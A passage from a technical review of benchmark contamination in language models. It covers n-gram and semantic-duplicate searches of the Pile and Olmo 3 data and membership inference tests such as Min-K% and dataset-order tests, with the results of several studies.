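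For Llama 1 with 65 billion parameters, the estimated gain was 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, 18 points on HumanEval, and at least 10 points each on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The estimated gains for the Pythia models were only about 2 to 8 points. Fewer test items were flagged in the Pile, and the Pythia models also gained less for each percentage point of the test that was flagged.

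### What ConTAM found in the Pile

All three Pythia models showed significant gains on BIG-Bench Hard, HumanEval, HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA, but none on GSM8K, MBPP or MATH (competition mathematics problems). The Pile did contain fragments of the last three tests, and the most lenient settings flagged up to about 90% of the items. Singh and colleagues suggest that the fragments were false alarms, or that the models were too weak to benefit from them.

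The release dates support the first explanation, at least for GSM8K and MBPP. Both came out in 2021, after the Pile was complete, so the Pile can't contain copies of the published tests. MATH also came out in 2021, but it uses competition problems, some of which could have been online earlier.

The same argument casts doubt on the gains on HumanEval and BIG-Bench Hard. These tests date from 2021 and 2022, so the Pythia models can't have trained on either as published. They may have trained on older material that the tests reuse. Or the flagged items may be easier, because common wording is more likely to match the corpus and is also easier for a model to handle. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and that only retraining without the flagged text would show its effect directly.

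Experimenters can check their own rule by applying it to a similar test that is newer than the corpus and doesn't draw on older sources. Any gain they find this way can't come from training on the test, so a gain of the same size on an older test isn't good evidence of recall.

### False alarms

Common wording causes many false alarms. In GSM8K, Singh and colleagues found matches on phrases such as "to make every square inch of the", which are unrelated to solving the problem. Elazar and colleagues found that the most common run of 10 tokens in the Pile is a row of 10 dashes. Emails often contain such rows above forwarded messages, as well as legal notices and signatures, so a rule that treats any match as copying would flag a large share of new emails.

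Names and quotations can produce longer matches. The name "National Counterintelligence and Security Center" fills almost all of a 50-character string, and Marone and Van Durme found it in both the Pile and a 2023 newspaper article. A new email that quotes a well-known speech will produce a much longer match. The match is correct for the speech, which the model may have memorised, but it doesn't show that the email was in the training data.

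Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the dirty items by what the matching document contained. For the Pile, the results were:

| What the matching document contains | Share of dirty items |
|---|---|
| The question and its answer, as in the test | 72.5% |
| The question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% |
| The question without its answer | 18.1% |
| Unrelated text that happens to match | 3.1% |

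The unrelated matches come from very short questions. For example, Xu and colleagues found "Where do you buy vegetables?", a question from a test of common sense, as a line of dialogue in another corpus.

Finding a question in the corpus without its answer matters whenever the experiment measures loss, but the effect on task scores is disputed, as described earlier. Such a match should therefore lead to a different decision for a quiz than for a collection of emails.

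### Misses

Exact search also misses real copies, often because of formatting. Suppose the corpus contains an email with a line break after every 75 characters, and the target has the same email with spaces instead of those breaks. A 50-character string matches only if it lies within a single line. Only 26 of every 76 strings do, so a word-for-word copy scores about 34% and would not count as dirty under the rule that Xu and colleagues used.

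Normalising whitespace fixes spacing mismatches only if the experimenter can do it in both the query and the corpus. Marone and Van Durme normalised both when they built their filter. Infini-gram mini indexes the text unchanged, including capitals and line breaks, so a user has to adapt the query instead, for example by searching for several shorter pieces, each taken from the middle of a line.

Tokenisation causes similar problems. Many tokenisers encode a word differently at the start of a line than after a space, and they may also split a number differently when the text around it changes. One changed token breaks every 8-token run that contains it, up to eight in total. Xu and colleagues avoid this by searching the bytes of the text. Allowing substitutions, as Llama 2's rule does, helps only if the number of tokens stays the same, because an extra token shifts every token after it.

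Mathematics is especially hard to match. A paper's source file may contain `\frac{1}{2}` in LaTeX, the typesetting language that most mathematicians use, while a web page has "1/2" and text extracted from a PDF has the two digits on separate lines. None of these match as strings. Removing punctuation doesn't help, because "frac" remains in only one of them. For the mathematics papers in Barnett's experiment, searching for the sentences between the formulas would be safer.

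One result suggests that a search can miss many copies. Xu and colleagues searched the Pile for passages from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia articles, and rated only 2.8% of them as dirty, even though the Pile includes English Wikipedia. The test is from 2016 and the Pile's copy of Wikipedia is from 2020, so editors had time to rewrite many passages, but formatting differences may also have hidden some copies.

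An experimenter can estimate the miss rate by taking passages known to be in the corpus, putting them through the same preparation as the target, and counting how many the search finds. Marone and Van Durme ran a simpler version of this test. They counted a passage as present if a chain of matches covered more than 90% of it, and this rule separated Pile passages from new newspaper text without error. Their Pile passages still had their original wording and format, though, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rule finds reformatted copies.

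## Finding paraphrases and deciding what counts as transfer

Clean-up removes differences in formatting but not in wording. In MATH, a collection of competition problems, one test question is "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and one training question is "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The answer to both is 81, but they share no run of more than two words, so n-gram matching would miss them. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that 79 MATH test questions (1.6%) had a reworded version in the training set.

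A semantic duplicate is a training text with the same meaning as a test item but different wording. It may be a paraphrase, a translation or a program rewritten in another programming language. A solved variant is less similar to the test item, because it is a different problem that can be solved the same way. In a GSM8K test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In a training problem, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half one person's age and twice another's. In both problems, the task is to find the sum of the other two people's current ages. The answers, 50 and 47, both equal half of Emil's or Diane's future age plus twice their current age, so a model that has memorised one solution only has to swap the numbers to solve the other problem.

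### Searching by meaning

To find such texts, researchers usually search in two stages. An embedding model first turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two texts' vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each target item, the experimenter collects the corpus texts with the highest similarity. A person or a language model then compares each of these texts with the target item and decides whether it is a duplicate.

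The second stage is necessary because no single similarity threshold works. Yang and colleagues found that an embedding model gives unrelated questions about abstract algebra high similarity scores, so a threshold of 0.4 flags many of them, while a threshold of 0.8 misses reworded questions about sociology. They tested several detectors on three subjects from MMLU, using 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs per test. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of duplicates found with the share of flags that are correct, and equal 1 for a perfect detector.

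| Detector | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Standard embeddings | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.18 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.11 to 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Embeddings, then a language model as judge | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.99 |

These scores are better than an experimenter should expect in practice, because half of the pairs were duplicates. In a real corpus nearly all candidates are unrelated, so even a low error rate produces many false duplicates. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs and reads 100 of them for each test item will flag at least one for about 63% of the items.

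| Choice | Risk |
|---|---|
| Embedding model | One trained mainly on English misses translations; a multilingual one may miss English paraphrases |
| Number of neighbours | Too few leaves duplicates unread; too many gives the judge more chances to err |
| Judging rule | A strict rule misses solved variants; a loose one counts ordinary background knowledge |
| Judge | People are slow; models make errors that only hand-labelled pairs can reveal |

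Software can compare the structure of two programs while ignoring variable names and layout. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, used a plagiarism detector that does this on the Pile's GitHub files. The detector was too slow to run on everything, so they first picked the 500 passages closest to each solution by edit distance, the number of characters one has to change to turn one string into another. They found perfect matches, by edit distance or by the detector, for 3.6% of the solutions in MBPP and 12.2% of those in HumanEval.

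Both tests are newer than the Pile, so programmers must have written the same short functions before the tests existed. Some matched programs do something different from the test solution. In the Stack, a large collection of source code, the detector gave a perfect score to a program that counts numbers at or below zero, although the test solution counts numbers at or above zero.

### The soft-contamination study of Olmo 3

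For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran the largest search for semantic duplicates so far. They embedded a random 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model, and all of its later training data, about 260 GB of text altogether. This took two days on eight high-end graphics processors. At that rate, embedding the raw text of the Pile would take about a week.

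For each test item, one study took 100 close matches from each of five training datasets and had a Gemini model judge every pair. A stronger Gemini model then checked the flagged pairs. The study found a semantic duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test made from programming competitions, and for every problem in MBPP. With only the closest match, the figure for CodeForces was 28%, so studies that check fewer matches will report less contamination.

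The team counted a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve the problem it describes would be enough to solve the test problem. Most of these duplicates are not paraphrases. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts describe different problems that the same algorithm solves. Only 10% and 19%, respectively, are ordinary paraphrases in the same language.

Judging errors cannot easily explain the MBPP figure, because the judge accepted about 40% of the MBPP candidates but at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates that the team had labelled by hand. The CodeForces figure of 76% is less certain. The team confirmed 1,150 of roughly 234,000 candidate pairs, or 0.5%, so even a few false positives per thousand could account for much of the figure. The judge accepted no unrelated pairs in the CodeForces check, but 23 problems of each type are too few to measure such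 a low rate. Other errors lower the figure. The judge missed 30% of the cases in which the CodeForces problem was a special case of the training problem, and the team did not search 99% of the pretraining data.

Standard filters removed few of the duplicates. The best single method caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and all methods together caught 11% of them and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. These figures slightly understate how well the filters work, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data and removed some of the easy cases.

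### What training on the duplicates did

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a test (the "seen" half) and measured accuracy on the original items in both halves. They did this for MBPP, for the murder mysteries in MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, and for ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. As a control, they also fine-tuned on the corpus texts most similar to the test items that were not duplicates. The table gives accuracy in per cent, seen half first:

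| Fine-tuned on | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (whole test) | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 / 87.9 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates (whole test) | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

The MuSR duplicates in the table keep the solution but change the story and the clues about the innocent suspect. Training on them raised accuracy by up to 22 points. The ZebraLogic duplicates in the table are plain paraphrases, and training on them had almost no effect. Training on a version that also shuffled the clues and replaced the categories lowered accuracy by almost 9 points.

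The 22-point gain is not good evidence that semantic duplicates inflate scores through recall. The training items for the unseen half of MuSR were new mysteries of the same type, and that half improved as much as the seen half. Duplicates therefore had no measurable extra effect, and the model must have learned how to solve this kind of puzzle. Part of the gain came from the worked solutions in the training data, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, since accuracy reached only about 82% with solutions from a weaker model.

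The team calls this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on new items from the same test but not on a related test. They checked for wider improvement with a second test for each benchmark. Fine-tuning on MuSR duplicates left scores on another set of mysteries at about 28%, close to the 24% expected from guessing, so that test could hardly have detected an improvement. The second test for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. Only MBPP and HumanEval are closely matched, and fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score from 55% to 67%, which looks more like ordinary transfer.

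Another experiment used a more realistic amount of duplication. From the MBPP results, the team estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given item. They fine-tuned three base models in two ways, once on 10,000 ordinary examples and once on the same set with 500 examples replaced by MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 seen items. After ten passes, the models trained with duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher than the others on unseen items and 13 to 17 points higher on seen items. The difference between these two gains, 3 to 6 points, is a better estimate of what the duplicates added beyond practice on MuSR-style problems than the full gain on seen items.

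Even this experiment doesn't show that published MuSR scores are too high, because the team found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched. They took the rate from MBPP, whose short, common programs are much more likely to have duplicates. Duplicating all 125 items at once also made MuSR puzzles 5% of the training set.

### Why some models gain nothing from paraphrases

Yang and colleagues had reported much larger gains in 2023. They trained Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters on reworded MMLU test questions for 16 passes, and its accuracy rose from 55% to 86%. Training on Chinese translations of the questions and answer options instead raised accuracy on the English test to 81%. Training on reworded GSM8K problems raised accuracy on that test from 29% to 95%. They held out no items, so the results don't separate recall from practice, but practice alone can't teach a model the answers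 to thousands of factual questions.

By contrast, paraphrased MMLU questions left the Hubble models at the level of guessing, and paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles did almost nothing for Olmo 3. Several differences could explain this:

- **Stage of training.** The Llama 2 model took its test right after training on nothing but the reworded questions. The Hubble models met theirs among 100 billion or more tokens of other text. As Bordt and colleagues showed, enough further training can erase even 144 exact copies.
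- **Number of passes.** In the realistic experiment, Olmo 3 gained nothing on unseen items after five passes and 11 points after ten, though about half of that lead came from a fall in the clean model's accuracy.
- **Ability.** The newest of the three models, Qwen3.5, already had a lead of 13 points after five passes. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, report that translations and other semantic duplicates act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable.
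- **Type of task.** MuSR and ZebraLogic gave opposite results with the same model and the same training method. A fact can help in any wording, but a logic grid needs a new chain of deductions whenever the clues change. However, Olmo 3's original training data contained exact copies of at least half of ZebraLogic, which may have left paraphrases little to add.

Concentrated training on a fairly capable model probably explains most of the difference between Llama 2 and the Hubble models. Putting paraphrases into the pretraining data of a model strong enough to answer the questions would settle this, but none of these studies did that. For Pythia, a paraphrase that occurs once or twice among 300 billion tokens probably has little effect on accuracy. These studies report only task scores, so the effect on loss is unknown.

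### Whether similarity to the Pile predicts performance

In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested whether models do better on tests that resemble their training data, as we would expect if related text helps so much. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and the Pile, among others. When they translated one task into several languages, Pythia did best on English, the language closest to the Pile. But across the different tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of language and reasoning problems, none of their six similarity measures predicted Pythia's score. The questions it answered correctly were also no closer to individual documents in the Pile than those it got wrong.

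With fewer than 20 tasks and a strict correction for multiple tests, only a correlation of about 0.7 or more would have counted as significant, so the study may have missed weaker relationships. A simpler example from the same study is more convincing. Pythia could classify forum posts by whether they were about bicycles or theoretical computer science, but did no better than chance at classifying them by whether they were written before or after noon, even though the texts, and so their similarity to the Pile, were nearly the same in both tasks.

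Studies that look for specific shared content do find a relationship between overlap and performance. In Riddell and colleagues' study, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model solved 40% of MBPP problems in the tenth with the closest matches in the Pile, and 8% in the tenth with the most distant matches. The problems with close matches may simply be easier, but Riddell and colleagues were able to check this for the Stack. A model trained on the Stack solved 71% of the MBPP problems with matches there and 34% of the rest. A model trained on the Pile did worse than average on the same matched problems, so they were not just easier. This check was not possible for HumanEval and the Pile, because most of the matched problems also had matches in the Stack.

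In *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024), Wang, Antoniades and colleagues counted how often a phrase from a question and a related phrase from its answer occur in the same Pile document. These counts predicted the Pythia models' probabilities best for trivia questions, less well for MMLU, and not significantly for translation. The researchers report no long overlaps between the Pile and their tests. But the infini-gram mini search rated 13% of a sample of MMLU questions as dirty in the Pile, so verbatim copies may account for part of the MMLU result.

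In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) found that Pythia and OLMo models also did better on PIQA items when the 7-token sequences in the correct answer were more common than those in the wrong one. Replacing nouns and verbs with synonyms cut accuracy on three tests of word prediction and everyday reasoning by 16% to 28% of its original level. Some of that drop may be unrelated to the training data, because a dictionary synonym can keep the meaning and still sound odd.

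Cosine similarity is useful for finding candidates, but not for estimating how much a score is inflated. A target can be close to the Pile in subject and style without its score gaining anything, while a single document containing the answer can raise the score a great deal.

### Where the confound begins

Transfer means learning from related text, so an experimenter can't treat all related text as contamination. Palavalli and colleagues count text as contamination if it gives information about the correct answer. Their taxonomy covers leaks of all or part of a test set, test items scattered among other documents, and items that are reworded, partly removed or surrounded by extra text. If the task is to summarise a book, a different summary of that book also counts, because it is another correct answer. They don't count general knowledge of the language or training on related datasets, although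 they note that such training may undermine a claim that a result is zero-shot.

This works fairly well for questions with answers, but is less clear for running text and solved variants. Four simple rules are possible, but each gives the wrong result in some cases. The table shows which rules would flag five cases, and whether the corpus would help as much with new material of the same kind.

| Case | Same string | Same answer | Same source document | Same template | Would new material get the same help? |
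|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new statistics textbook restates Bayes' theorem | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, since other textbooks state it too |
| A word problem with changed numbers | No | No | No | Yes | Only if new problems reuse the template |
| A test asks for the volume of a sphere in Python, and the corpus has a C version | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, since the formula is everywhere |
| New reading questions about a Wikipedia article in the corpus | No | Yes | Yes | No | No, if the new articles aren't in the corpus |
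| A new company email ends with a standard legal notice | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, since many companies use such notices |

Spiesberger and colleagues list the sphere example as an equivalent pair. Its C program gives the wrong answer because C rounds 4/3 down to 1 when both numbers are integers. A model could still learn the formula from it, as it could from any geometry book.

The last column suggests a better rule, which is that related text is a confound to the extent that it helps more with the test items than with the new material they represent. Whether text about Bayes' theorem is a confound therefore depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Anyone measuring how well a model predicts new statistics textbooks can count familiarity with the theorem as transfer. But if the model has to prove the theorem, and the aim is to learn whether it can prove new ones, a proof in another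 textbook is a confound even if it shares no sentence with the expected answer.

By the same rule, the MuSR result can be read in two ways. Practice on murder mysteries is legitimate transfer if the aim is to solve more murder mysteries, but a confound if the score is supposed to measure reasoning in general. Spiesberger and colleagues accept part of this point, writing that shallow generalisation may matter little in practice if developers can cover all common tasks in training.

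An experimenter could excuse almost any overlap by choosing a narrow enough aim, but that aim would support only a narrow conclusion. Readers can see this if the experimenter states the aim before searching the corpus. Reporting paraphrases, translations, solved variants and shared algorithms separately also helps, because someone with a different aim can then decide differently which overlaps to excuse.

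The Enron emails need a stricter check than a string search. Suppose two employees describe the same gas contract in different words, and only one of their emails is in the Pile. Training on that email may help the model predict the names, prices and dates in the other. If the experiment uses the Enron emails to represent those of other companies, whose contracts the Pile doesn't describe, this help is a confound, and the experimenter would need to search by meaning to find such paraphrases.

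## Testing the model for signs of prior exposure

Searching for overlap requires a copy of the pretraining corpus, and most developers don't publish theirs. Even when the corpus is public, a match shows only that the model trained on a passage, not that it retained any of it. In either case, an experimenter can test the model itself using membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. These tests reliably detect text that has dozens of copies in the training data, but they barely detect text with one or two, such as most Enron emails in the Pile.

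### Completing a passage

The simplest test needs only the text a model generates. As in the extraction tests described earlier, the tester gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. A looser version allows a few differences.

A model can sometimes complete a passage that was not in its training data, so completion does not prove exposure. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every document and recorded which of these passages each model could complete from the first 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed about 152,000. The researchers deleted these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models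 still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

The main reason was that Liu and colleagues had deleted only exact copies. They checked a few of the passages the models could still complete and found near-duplicates of each in the training data. When they deleted all text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the new models completed only about 1%, and a larger share of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* repeats the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and many of the passages this model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate.

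Whether a model saw an exact copy of a passage or a near-duplicate matters less in a transfer experiment than in a copyright case, because recalling either inflates the result. Patterns and boilerplate are a bigger problem, because a model can complete them without having trained on the passage. The tester can give the same prompts to a model that can't have trained on the passages, as Carlini and colleagues did with GPT-2, and ignore any passage that both models complete.

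A failed completion is much less informative than a successful one, because recall can lower the loss on a text well before the model can reproduce it exactly, as happened in the Hubble experiments.

### Scores from token probabilities

Other tests use the probability that the model gives to each token of a text, which many commercial services don't reveal. The simplest test uses the loss, on the assumption that a model predicts text better after training on it. But easy text also has a low loss, so most tests try to correct for difficulty.

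One correction subtracts the loss under a reference model, which should have trained on similar text but not on the target:

$$f_{\text{ref}}(x) = \ell_M(x) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

In the invented example from the first section, a perfect reference model would give a difference of 0 for the log file and −0.7 for the email, which correctly picks out the email. But good reference models are hard to find because separately collected web corpora contain many of the same pages.

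A tester without a second model can divide the loss by the text's length in bytes after compression with zlib, a standard program:

$$f_{\text{zlib}}(x) = \frac{\ell_M(x)}{\text{zlib}(x)}$$

One test divides the model's average loss on a text by the text's compressed length. Repetitive text has low loss, but it also compresses well, so the smaller denominator offsets the low loss. Compressed length grows with the length of the text, while average loss does not, so scores are comparable only between texts of similar length.

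Min-K% ignores the easy tokens and averages over the *k*% that the model found least likely:

$$f_{\text{Min-K}}(x) = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{t \in K} -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *K* is the set of those tokens, and *k* is often 20. Suppose a text has ten tokens. The model gives eight of them a probability of 0.5 whether or not it trained on the text, and training raises the other two from 0.01 to 0.05. The average loss falls only from 1.48 to 1.15, but the Min-K% score falls from 4.6 to 3.0. The test is based on the idea that unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model gives very low probability, and seen text contains fewer.

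Min-K%++ also considers how surprising a token is compared with the alternatives:

$$f_{\text{Min-K++}}(x) = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{t \in K} \frac{\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities across the vocabulary at that position, under the model's own predictions. A name with a probability of 1% is unremarkable if the model considered a hundred names about equally likely, but very surprising if it gave 95% to a different word. This test needs the full set of next-token probabilities at each position. A high score suggests exposure, whereas for the other four tests a low score does.

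### Testing the order of a dataset

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whole datasets that gives a valid p-value and requires only the model's log-probability for a sequence of text. If the order of a dataset's items is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the dataset should not systematically give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, but a model that trained on the published file may.

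In the basic version, the tester joins the items in their published order, measures the log-probability, and does the same for *m* random shuffles:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles more likely than the published order}}{m + 1}$$

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and reaching very small values takes far too many shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer to divide the dataset into about 50 blocks of neighbouring items. For each block, they take the log-probability of the published order and subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

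They tried this on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. For the three test sets inserted once, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.48, so the method did not detect them. For the seven inserted at least 10 times, every p-value was below 10<sup>−10</sup>. In further training runs, the method needed around four copies to detect a test set reliably. For Pythia-1.4B, the p-values on eight public test sets ranged from 0.36 to 0.97.

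The guarantee fails if the published order is not arbitrary. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files for at least one of two models that could not have trained on MMLU: GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and a model trained only on biomedical papers. Running the test on models known to be clean is therefore a necessary check.

The test also detects only exposure to the dataset as a file. It does not work for the Enron emails, because the Pile stores them as separate documents and mixes them with its other text. Pythia could have memorised every email without learning any order among them.

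### Near-random results on the Pile

The Pile has long been the standard dataset for these tests because its held-out splits provide unseen text from the same sources. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests on deduplicated Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They reported AUROC, the chance that a test ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model on the Pile as a whole, the loss test scored 0.513 and the best test, which uses a reference model, scored 0.558. GitHub was the only source on which any test scored above 0.6, with scores reaching 0.717.

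Duan and colleagues give two reasons. First, the models made little more than one pass through a huge corpus, so a typical text left little trace. In other models trained on repeated data, the scores rose steadily with the number of passes. Second, seen and unseen text overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in held-out Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in held-out GitHub files.

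When they kept only held-out texts with little such overlap, the loss test's score on biomedical papers rose from 0.506 to 0.780. They don't recommend this as a way to improve the test, because the remaining texts are unusual and would have higher loss anyway.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, point out a further flaw in comparisons of this kind. EleutherAI removed duplicates from the training set but not from the held-out splits, so the two differ slightly. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using a deduplicated Pythia checkpoint from near the end of its first pass over the data. They compared text the model had already trained on with text from later in that pass's random order, which would still be new to it. Six tests on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none did significantly better than chance. The study left out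 the two largest Pythia models and the simple reference-model test, which did best in the earlier study.

These are averages over ordinary text, so Pythia may still recall some passages. As described earlier, the largest Pythia models can reproduce many passages word for word.

### How dates produced false successes

Other studies reported much higher scores, often because their seen and unseen texts came from different years. The best-known example is WikiMIA, a benchmark that counts Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as seen and articles from after the start of 2023 as unseen. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simple classifier learned to separate the two groups by counting words, without using a language model's output. It detected 94.7% of the seen articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones, far better than any published test on that benchmark. A test can therefore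 score well on WikiMIA by recognising old articles.

Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect on Pythia. They kept the model and the seen articles the same but replaced the held-out Wikipedia articles with ones written from August 2023 onwards. The reference-model test's score for the 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

Badly matched groups can also hide a difference, so a tester can't assume that a mismatch makes every result too high. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built closely matched groups of seen and unseen text for the OLMo 2 models, then repeated their tests with seen text chosen at random. On mathematical web pages, the random selection raised the loss test's score by 0.29 and lowered the compressed-length test's score by 0.31.

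In a transfer experiment, a difference in loss between Enron emails from 2001 and private emails from 2024 is not enough to show recall. The experimenter should first train a classifier to distinguish the two groups using only their text. If it succeeds, differences in the model's scores may have nothing to do with exposure.

### Scores when the number of copies is known

The Hubble models avoid this problem because the researchers inserted text at random. Wei and colleagues compared inserted items with similar items they had left out. The table gives AUROC on MMLU questions for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

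| Copies | Loss | Compressed length | Min-K% | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.523 | 0.529 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.628 | 0.593 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.857 | 0.775 | 0.854 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.986 |

Book passages and invented biographies gave similar results, with scores of 0.52 to 0.57 for one copy. Min-K%++ is usually the best choice when there are few copies but loses its advantage when there are many.

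A better reference model doesn't solve the problem. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about adjusting inflated scores, tried the standard Hubble model, which had no insertions, as the reference. This is close to an ideal reference, but the test using it still scored only 0.529 on MMLU items with one copy in the training data, while the other tests scored 0.53 to 0.56. The effect of one copy seems small compared with the ordinary variation between two training runs.

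How well these tests detect exposure depends on the kind of text as well as the number of copies. In Shi and colleagues' matched comparison of 15 tests, compressed length, one of the oldest, did best, with an average AUROC of 0.68. The more effective tests averaged 0.90 on worked solutions to school mathematics problems that occurred 1.25 times in the training data, but only 0.62 on web pages that occurred nine times. OLMo 2 was trained on the mathematics late, which probably helped but can't be the whole explanation, because other text from the late stages, such as chat conversations, was no easier to detect than web pages. Someone who tests transfer to a published set of mathematics problems therefore has a better chance of detecting exposure than someone who uses emails.

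### What a flagged item means

A test for prior exposure can beat chance and still be wrong about most of the items it flags. Suppose 200 of 1,000 benchmark items were in the pretraining data, and the test flags 10% of those items and 5% of the rest. It then flags 20 seen items and 40 unseen ones, so only a third of the flagged items were in the data. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60, which is better than almost all the results on Pythia.

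Deleting the flagged items would only reduce the share of test items that were in the pretraining data from 20% to 19% (180 of the remaining 940). If the pretraining data contained 64 copies of each seen item, the detection method would find nearly all 200, and 83% of the items it flagged would be ones the model had seen.

### Newer methods

In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) try to get a stronger signal than the model's ordinary output provides by training the model further, which requires access to its weights. They give the model the start of each candidate text, sample several continuations, and reward those that resemble the true ending or one of several decoy endings. After some rounds of this reinforcement learning, they sample again and measure how close the new continuations are to the true ending. They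 expect the model to recover text from its original training data more easily than it learns new text.

Their stronger version scored 0.92 on scientific papers and 0.78 on books, compared with 0.82 and 0.74 for sampling continuations without further training. However, the unseen papers and books were newer than the seen ones. The method scored only 0.61 on a set that reduces this problem by pairing versions of the same Wikipedia articles. It seems to find more than the older tests, which mostly scored below 0.5 on the paired articles, but the difference in dates probably contributed to its highest scores.

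Another approach is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, describes an earlier probe that scored 0.698 on WikiMIA with a Pythia model. On Oren and colleagues' deliberately contaminated model, where dates couldn't help distinguish the two groups of text, it scored 0.540 for one copy of a text and 0.519 for two. Braun designed a probe that corrects for differences between the groups, and found no sign of exposure in four well-matched comparisons using the Pile. One result looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction. It is still unclear whether models have an internal signal of familiarity.

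For a closed model that returns only text, the tester can measure how much repeated answers vary. CDD samples 50 answers to a question and counts how many nearly match the model's most likely answer, on the theory that a model that has memorised an answer will keep giving it. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested this by fine-tuning small Pythia models on known numbers of copies of mathematics and programming problems. With one copy of each problem, CDD separated seen from unseen problems with 50% to 53% accuracy in all nine combinations of dataset and fine-tuning method shown for the largest model, while the loss test reached 100% in one of them.

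CDD, which looks for repetitive answers, worked only when the model had memorised the text almost word for word. With 10 copies of the school mathematics problems, its accuracy was 96% after full fine-tuning but 51% after a lighter method that trained under 0.2% as many weights. The loss test still reached 78% with the lighter method, so recall can lower loss without making the answers repetitive. These accuracies are higher than one would get in pretraining, where the copies are mixed with billions of tokens of other text.

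Stronger detection of pretraining text is possible with much more computing power. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 result that succeeds by pretraining many reference models, but this took too much computing power for them to try on their benchmark. An experimenter with enough could instead retrain the model without the target and measure the effect of recall directly.

### What a negative result allows one to say

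A test that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found exposure had there been any. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to estimate this for a whole set of items, where many weak signals can add up. The tester first runs the test on comparable items that the model is known to have seen and not seen, and calculates

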